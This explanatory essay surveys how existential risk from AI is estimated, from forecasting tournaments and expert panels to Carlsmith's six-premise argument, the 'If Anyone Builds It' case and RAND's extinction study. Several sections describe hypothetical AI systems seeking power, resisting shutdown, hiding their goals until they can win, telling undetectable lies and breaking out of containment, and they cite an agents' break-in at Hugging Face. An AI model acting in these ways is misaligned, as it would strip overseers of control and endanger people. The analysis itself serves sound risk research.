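Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. People who weigh evidence impartially should usually draw closer as they share their reasons. The researchers attribute the lack of movement to participants looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and doing so more freely on questions where no result would embarrass them. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

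The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would honestly give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are harder to excuse, though they may arise only because worried people spend their time with other worried people.

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one participant described being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten their own reasoning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he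 disagreed. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met.

The gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% also partly reflects differences between the two communities. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about existential risk. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% did, against 19% of superforecasters), and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. A different sample of AI experts might therefore have given a different number.

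The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Alexander, the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and they mostly stood by their answers.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

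| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This result seems to favor the experts, but their optimism about technology made them less accurate on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by more than superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters in neither group did better than a simple rule that assumed nothing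 would change or one that extended the current trend.

The superforecasters' misses on AI are a stronger reason to distrust their timelines than to distrust their extinction forecasts, which also depend on how dangerous advanced AI would be. The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, since they all came from rapid progress in the same kind of model. Superforecasters who assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070 still gave only a 1% chance of extinction. They might give a higher probability if they expected AGI in 2030, because people would have less time to make it safe, but the follow-up survey didn't include that question.

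The institute also checked whether the participants with the best short-run scores were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so a forecaster's record on these questions is little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

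### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried experts. The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their estimates shouldn't be taken as typical of superforecasters or experts.

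The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing to each other and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant 31. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates said it wasn't because of arguments they had heard during the project. By the end, each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

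Their main task was to find cruxes, which are events observable by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe roughly tenfold, to about 1%. If no such finding came by 2030, the worried group would feel safer, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

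The institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. This average weights each possible result by how likely people thought it was, so an event that sceptics consider very unlikely can't shift their average much. But the gap would stay wide even if METR did report such abilities, because sceptics who had gone up to 1% would still be far below 20%.

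The groups also differed in what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried group's were mostly about progress in aligning AI. Faster economic growth, or better scores on many tests of ability, wouldn't have changed either group's mind much. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find more informative questions, and produced 75.

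Much of the disagreement was about the period after 2030. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many less common tasks would still need people. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

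Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The worried participants started from the fact that large mammals on most continents died out after a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

A reader of the results objected that this last difference might not be a matter of taste, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can simply point out that it never has. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He thought this one's failure to persuade people selected for predicting well was strong evidence against it. How strong depends on whether skill at forecasting elections and prices extends to events without precedent, and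 the 38 answered questions don't settle that.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey the panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

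The institute asked panellists to estimate the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe, which it again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is at most a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
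|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one that large happened. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

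Experts and superforecasters generally expect smaller AI disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. So superforecasters can be at least as pessimistic as experts about AI harm on a familiar scale. Panellists most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

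The 10% figure is the estimated chance of a catastrophe, not of extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was about a sixth of their median for catastrophe, and AI experts' was about a quarter. If similar ratios applied to the panel, its 2% and 10% would correspond to extinction risks of roughly 0.4% and 2%. This is only a guess at the scale, since the ratios come from forecasts that other people made four years earlier.

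The table also doesn't show that rapid progress multiplies the risk by five, because the 2% and 10% are opinions about worlds nobody has observed. Even if both figures are right, a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation or a fiercer race between countries, and these could account for part of the extra risk. A government that slowed AI down without changing them might not reduce the risk to 2%. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, so the 2% has to include the risk that AI that is only an assistant in 2030 overtakes people later, perhaps in 2040.

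The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. With rapid AI progress, the median was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% of it to AI. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a war or an engineered plague might count as an AI catastrophe. Other panellists rejected this view because they saw such threats as substantial in their own right.

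Turning these answers into one overall probability requires knowing how likely each scenario is. An earlier LEAP survey asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. When the institute published the survey in November 2025, it wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. Readers soon pointed out that the survey hadn't asked for those chances.

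A share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that 23 of every 100 panellists will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even though she is certain that most won't. Another expert, who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, might give the same answer. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

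We therefore can't weight the 10% by the 23%. If the danger under moderate progress is between the dangers in the other two scenarios, someone who shares the median expert's views should put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 10%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, which is higher than the 10% this broader panel gives when assuming it.

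## How is a probability built from an argument about AI?

One way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to lay out an argument for it step by step, give each step a probability and multiply. This shows where the number comes from, which a survey answer need not do. In the best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises and arrived at a probability of about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith was a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, which later funded the project with the eleven sceptics.

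His 5% estimate is for an existential catastrophe in which AI systems permanently take power from nearly all humans, so estimating the probability of extinction would require at least one more step.

### Six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand fairly accurately what they could gain by having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He argues that by 2070:

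1. Timelines: it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage.
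5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true. This follows from the rule for the chance that two things both happen:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A*).

His 65% for high-impact failures, for example, assumes that people can build APS systems, want to, and find the safe kind much harder to make. Without those assumptions, the number would have to be lower, because in many possible futures nobody builds such systems. Multiplying that lower number by the probabilities of the assumptions would count the same doubt twice.

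Carlsmith gave 65% for timelines and 80% for incentives. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools do the work and nobody needs a planning agent. He gave only 40% for alignment difficulty. He expects a system that is safe in every possible situation to be very hard to build, but thinks one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets could be much easier, and that ordinary testing should expose many of the situations where it behaves badly. He gave 65% for high-impact failures and 40% for disempowerment. The threshold for a high-impact failure, a trillion dollars of damage, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of humanity losing control of its future. He gave 95% to the last premise and said he hadn't thought about it very much.

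0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

He would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives only the new total. Modest changes to the individual numbers are enough to double the total. If he had raised each of the first five by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, the product would have gone from 5% to 10%.

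### What other people got from the same premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to score Carlsmith's premises. The table compares their medians from May 2023 with his original numbers. The "product" columns show the product of all the figures down to that row.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product | Superforecasters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
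| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Halfway down the table, the superforecasters are twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith. They disagree most about what happens after people deploy the dangerous systems. Carlsmith gave a 26% chance that these systems would do a trillion dollars of damage and then disempower humanity, while the superforecasters' medians imply about 1.3%, which is 21 times lower. The last row matters less and is partly a question of ethics, since someone who expects AI rulers to create a good future may not call the loss of human power a catastrophe.

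When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole chain directly, they gave 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The two figures needn't match, because the median forecaster on one premise is often not the median forecaster on the next. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith shifted his estimate slightly toward theirs, but he found their written arguments unpersuasive and wasn't sure how much to trust forecasting skill on events so far in the future.

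Twelve other reviewers, among them philosophers and AI safety researchers, gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half of them gave 2% or less. Nate Soares gave the highest estimate, and the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest. Thorstad put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%, and those two steps alone multiply to one in 200,000.

The breakdown shows when people reach similar totals for different reasons. The philosopher David Wallace ended at 2% mainly because he saw only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. If that became certain, his other numbers would imply about 17%. The same change would raise Carlsmith's original total only from 5% to 8%. News that AI is advancing quickly should therefore raise Wallace's estimate much more than Carlsmith's.

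### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Someone who gives each of six premises a 90% probability gets a total of only 53% (0.9⁶). At 95% each the total is 74%, and at 80% it is 26%. Carlsmith's own total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for every premise.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, and six stages at 50% each give 1.6%.

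People can go wrong even when they multiply conditional probabilities, by adjusting them too little for the success of earlier stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* explains that to estimate the probability of a late stage, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which every earlier stage succeeded, and learn from that success. For example, a candidate who has won every contest up to March is stronger than he looked in August.

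An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, and that each of four bad steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The true chance that all four happen is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2, or about 33%. A forecaster who conditioned properly would give 50% for the first step and 82% for the second, because the first step happening is strong evidence that AI is hard to control.

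Carlsmith admits this danger and names two more. People hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so adding premises lowers the total even when the premises are obvious. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its claims onto Carlsmith's, adds the premise that some AI systems will know whether they are being trained or used. A reader who gave that premise 90% out of caution would cut the estimate by a tenth.

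The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. Developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to seize power. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on his estimate for AI catastrophes in general.

To check for these biases, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Soares would instead ask how many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 33%.

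In his review, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, worried about the fallacy. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Both his direct estimate and the superforecasters' were higher than the products of their separate probabilities, as Yudkowsky would predict. But Kokotajlo may have included other routes, and the superforecasters' gap may be due to the use of medians. Even a fivefold correction would raise the superforecasters' 0.2% only to 1%, far below Kokotajlo's figures, so most of the disagreement is in the premises.

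### Or too high?

Breaking a story into steps can also make it too convincing. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Another group judged how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by the same break. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the second group gave a higher probability, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. The AI Impacts respondents who gave a higher probability when the question named a cause may have made the same mistake.

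A conditional chain encourages this error because the forecaster has to accept each premise before judging the next. After four premises she is imagining a world where AI is seizing power, and a fifth may seem natural. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) mentions critics who blame "charismatic extinction narratives" for distorting attention. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own report, which describes "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, and he thinks this must affect his judgment.

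Nobody has measured which of the two biases is larger. A forecaster can still estimate the total probability of extinction both directly and by multiplying, then do the same for survival. If the estimates are inconsistent, at least one is wrong.

### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord, another philosopher, used far fewer steps. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at 1 in 10. He started with about a 1 in 2 chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within the century, which he took to be the overall view of AI experts. If that happens, he wrote, we shouldn't be shocked if such systems inherit our future, especially since aligning them looks so difficult. His estimate implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if AI reaches that level.

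Ord thinks it is better to start from an overall impression of the risk and then adjust it. Many people would instead start with a tiny probability for any unprecedented disaster and raise it only when they see hard evidence. The two approaches converge when there is plenty of evidence, but there is little about AI, so much of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate comes from his starting point.

Ord avoids the problems of a long chain, but gives critics less to examine. Someone who thinks his 1 in 5 is too high can't tell whether Ord expects alignment to fail, people to ignore warnings or AI to win a struggle for power. Carlsmith's original numbers give a comparable figure of 8% once APS systems are feasible. Ord was imagining more capable AI and a longer period, so their views may be closer than these figures are.

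### "If anyone builds it"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the default result is that everyone on Earth dies. They reject the assumption that catastrophe requires a long series of unlucky events.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, reconstructed the argument as four claims. The first, "reachable", is that more compute and data keep making AI more capable, and no barrier stops present methods short of superintelligence. The second, "unaligned", is that developers train these systems but can neither specify nor inspect the goals that result, that most goals make power useful, and that an AI merely indifferent to people could still kill them. The third is that a misaligned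 superintelligence would overpower any human control. The fourth is that the failure would be irreversible because the superintelligence would hide its goals until it had won. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also stress that humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time.

The title assumes that somebody has built superintelligence, so its truth depends only on the last three claims. If each is 90% likely, the conclusion is 73% likely. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a reader has to be about 98% sure of each claim. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the three claims don't each add much uncertainty, since an AI far more intelligent than all of humanity would almost certainly win and leave no second chance. The conclusion would then depend almost entirely on whether the AI would be misaligned in a way that kills people.

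*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of experts who reject different parts of this argument. One group expects superintelligence soon but thinks its makers will keep control of it and dominate everyone else. The other expects AI to take over much human work without becoming powerful enough to overturn the world order or end civilisation.

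Several replies come from people who take the danger seriously. In a 2022 essay answering an earlier version of Yudkowsky's case, Paul Christiano agreed that humanity has to align the first critically dangerous system correctly, but argued that researchers can learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. If he is right, "no second chance" applies only to that system and not to the research before it, which makes success much more likely. Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument but still expects humans to keep control, putting the chance of AI takeover at 22%.

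Carlsmith points out that alignment may fail only in part. Developers might remove an AI's tendency to harm people directly even if it still seeks power in other ways. Humans could lose control to such a system and survive. This possibility weakens the claim that everyone dies more than the case for worrying about disempowerment.

Barrett and colleagues accept some of the book's assumptions as close enough to true to reason with, including that a powerful misaligned AI would hide its aims until it was confident of winning. They are less sure that scaling will continue until it produces superintelligence. They note that the experiments in which AI learned the wrong goal used narrow systems, and that researchers dispute whether the results apply to language models. The book also assumes that developers will keep using current training methods. Barrett and colleagues suspect it would be hard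 to dismiss every serious objection to the argument, which is a problem for a claim of near-certainty but not for a claim of 10 or 20% probability.

Another reply is that none of this has happened. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) found no sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or intractable lethal misalignment in the record up to November 2025. That is some evidence against very short timelines, but little evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because there was none to observe.

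### Would an AI want power?

Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares all rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. An AI that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and neither could succeed if someone turned it off.

Researchers have tried to prove results of this kind. In a simplified version of their proofs, an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its preferences over the ten outcomes are completely random, its favourite is one of the nine in 90% of cases, which gives it a reason to keep running.

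Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and an AI could want to keep running without wanting to rule the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. He argues that a catastrophe requires the third claim and that the leading arguments for it don't establish it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

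The main reply is that an AI may not share such scruples. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, and an AI can learn the wrong goal from it. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems train on more varied data, and that none of the known examples comes close to a desire to disempower humanity. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

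GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan. The answer is much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do with real power, since a system that wanted power would have good reason to answer the same way. Carlsmith argues more generally that people can use tests to confirm that an AI knows how they want it to behave without finding out what it is trying to achieve.

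Thorstad's objection works well against the claim that almost any superintelligence would seize power. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which needs only some deployed systems to do so. If developers released 100 independent designs and each had a 1% chance of being a dangerous power-seeker, the chance of at least one would be 63%. In practice, the designs would share training methods, so their failures wouldn't be independent. The well-behaved systems could also help people stop the bad one. Ben Levinstein, who gave 12% in his review of Carlsmith's report, wanted more attention to that balance of power.

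### Would warnings bring correction?

The superforecasters' low total depends heavily on people noticing trouble and stopping it. Carlsmith also takes this possibility seriously. Weaker AI systems should misbehave first and be easier to catch, and he expects a good number of these "warning shots" before any trillion-dollar failure. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and governments have mostly kept away from human cloning. A frightening AI failure could similarly lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban.

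He gives three reasons not to count on it. First, noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and developers may fix only the symptom. For example, an AI penalised for lying may learn to tell only the lies that developers can't detect. Second, more capable systems will also be better at predicting which behaviour people will punish, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grows. Third, some companies or governments may carry on for profit or for fear of falling behind. Similarly, greenhouse gas emissions continued even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about climate change by the 1980s. One reviewer objected that far more people can burn fuel than can build advanced AI, which should make AI easier to control.

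If misbehaviour by an AI counts as evidence of danger, good behaviour must count at least slightly as evidence of safety. Someone who suspects that an AI is hiding its misalignment can treat its good behaviour as very weak evidence, but can't treat both good and bad behaviour as reasons for more worry.

The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 resembles Carlsmith's examples of warning shots, which include breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. An event like this should raise the probability he gives to alignment being difficult, because it makes alignment look harder, and lower the probability he gives to disempowerment, because it gives people time to respond before AI is more powerful. If a reader raised the first from 40% to 60% and lowered the second from 40% to 25%, Carlsmith's original total would fall only from 5.1% to 4.8%.

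## What would have to happen for AI to kill everyone?

Carlsmith's six premises end with humanity permanently losing power, which people could live through. For humanity to go extinct, whatever kills most people must also kill those who live on remote islands, hide in shelters or learn to survive in the ruins.

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 830,000. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so the disease would have to kill 99.99994% of people to meet that threshold. The survivors would probably include whole communities that the disease never reached, so making it deadlier to those who catch it wouldn't be enough.

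Losing modern civilisation wouldn't necessarily finish off the survivors either. Grey and Segerie cite research that considers even a collapse without recovery extremely unlikely.

### From one failure to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path from an AI failure to a permanent catastrophe into steps and argue that each step needs its own evidence. The table applies their steps to extinction.

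| Step | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI system, or a person using one, can do serious harm with the access it really has |
| Spread | The damage passes to other systems and regions through links that exist in practice |
| Failed intervention | People notice too late, can't stop the process or can't afford to |
| Catastrophe | The harm reaches the scale of a whole civilisation |
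| Failed recovery | Survivors permanently lose the means to support themselves or have children |
| Extinction | Nobody remains alive, even in the most isolated groups |

Researchers can study the hazard step directly by testing what AI systems can do, though a system that can do something harmful won't necessarily do it. The Hugging Face break-in provides evidence about this step but little about the later ones.

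Research on infrastructure examines how damage spreads. The transport of food and medicine depends on communications, which depend on electricity, and mathematical models of linked networks show how a failure in one can bring down another. A failure can also slow its own repair, as when engineers can't coordinate because the phones are dead. But to apply these models to a real country, researchers need to know which systems depend on which and what backups exist.

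Intervening is easiest when a single model runs on known machines that somebody can switch off, and harder when copies run at several companies or when hospitals and banks depend on the system. Switching it off also doesn't undo what people have already done on its advice. Backups help only if they don't share the original system's weakness.

The last two steps have the least evidence. A society that hasn't recovered after a century might recover after three, so a long collapse isn't necessarily permanent. The steps needn't happen in order, and some disasters could skip several of them.

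Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of extinction, but they do show how the parts of an estimate fit together. If "permanent loss" means extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, then

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss if catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe).

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe, a 5% chance that it would lead to permanent loss if it happened, and a 2% chance that humanity permanently loses control without any catastrophe. Her total chance of permanent loss is 2.5%, but only 0.5 percentage points of that involve a catastrophe, and some of those catastrophes would leave survivors.

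The middle term can mislead people who look at it alone, because it can rise even as the world gets safer. If better emergency planning cut her 10% chance of a catastrophe to 4%, mostly by stopping the milder ones, and cut the 0.5% chance of permanent loss to 0.4%, the chance that a catastrophe leads to permanent loss would double from 5% to 10%.

### RAND's attempt to find a way

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the later steps in its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and his collaborators, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so one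 convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried.

They looked at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet.

For nuclear war, they considered governments giving AI a role in launch decisions, AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and AI taking control of weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads exploded, people are too numerous and widely scattered for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. This contradicts a common belief. A CNN report carried by Scripps News in September 2026, for example, describes nuclear weapons as generally understood to be capable of ending all human life.

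The team was less sure about pathogens. It couldn't determine whether they present a likely extinction risk, but it couldn't rule one out. The main obstacle it found was that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and an AI would then have to find and kill them.

Deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team was unclear about what AI would contribute to such a plan, and the plan would also have to escape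 international monitoring.

RAND found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but did not rule it out. It concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The need for human maintainers is a serious obstacle for present-day AI. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would probably shut down before it could reach the last survivors. An AI that understood this would have reason to wait until machines could maintain their own hardware. The obstacle matters less for planetary heating, because the gases would stay in the air for centuries even if the AI shut down. The Sociable doesn't list the ability to run without human maintainers among the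 minimum requirements for that scenario, although Vermeer says an AI without all four would fail.

Studying the methods one at a time may make extinction look harder than it is. RAND acknowledges that an attacker could combine them, so that no single method would have to kill everyone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But combining methods would also require the attacker to control more systems and hide more activity.

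### Killing people on purpose

Scribner describes two broad dangers: people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. An AI outside human control might kill people to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Neither motive requires it to kill everyone, since a few thousand survivors without electricity could do little to threaten it.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, argues against RAND that conquerors seldom need to kill the whole population. In 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million, and led the country to surrender. The group argues that an AI could take control in a similar way and cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed it liked.

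This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single attack. RAND's isolated communities would be much less safe if an AI had decades to look for them and nobody was left to stop it. But the Dutch example also shows that loss of control is far from extinction. The great majority of the Dutch survived the occupation, which outside armies ended after five years. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies, so its rule could be permanent. Still, unless it had a reason to kill the people it ruled, the result would be disempowerment rather than extinction.

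### Killing people as a side effect

Nate Soares thinks AI could kill everyone out of indifference. He told CNN that if escaped AIs didn't care about people and had any goal that more computers would help them achieve, they would by default make the world uninhabitable for humans. They would build power stations, factories and robots until these had taken the land or changed the climate that people depend on. People have driven many animals to extinction in this way, by clearing forests for farmland with no wish to harm them.

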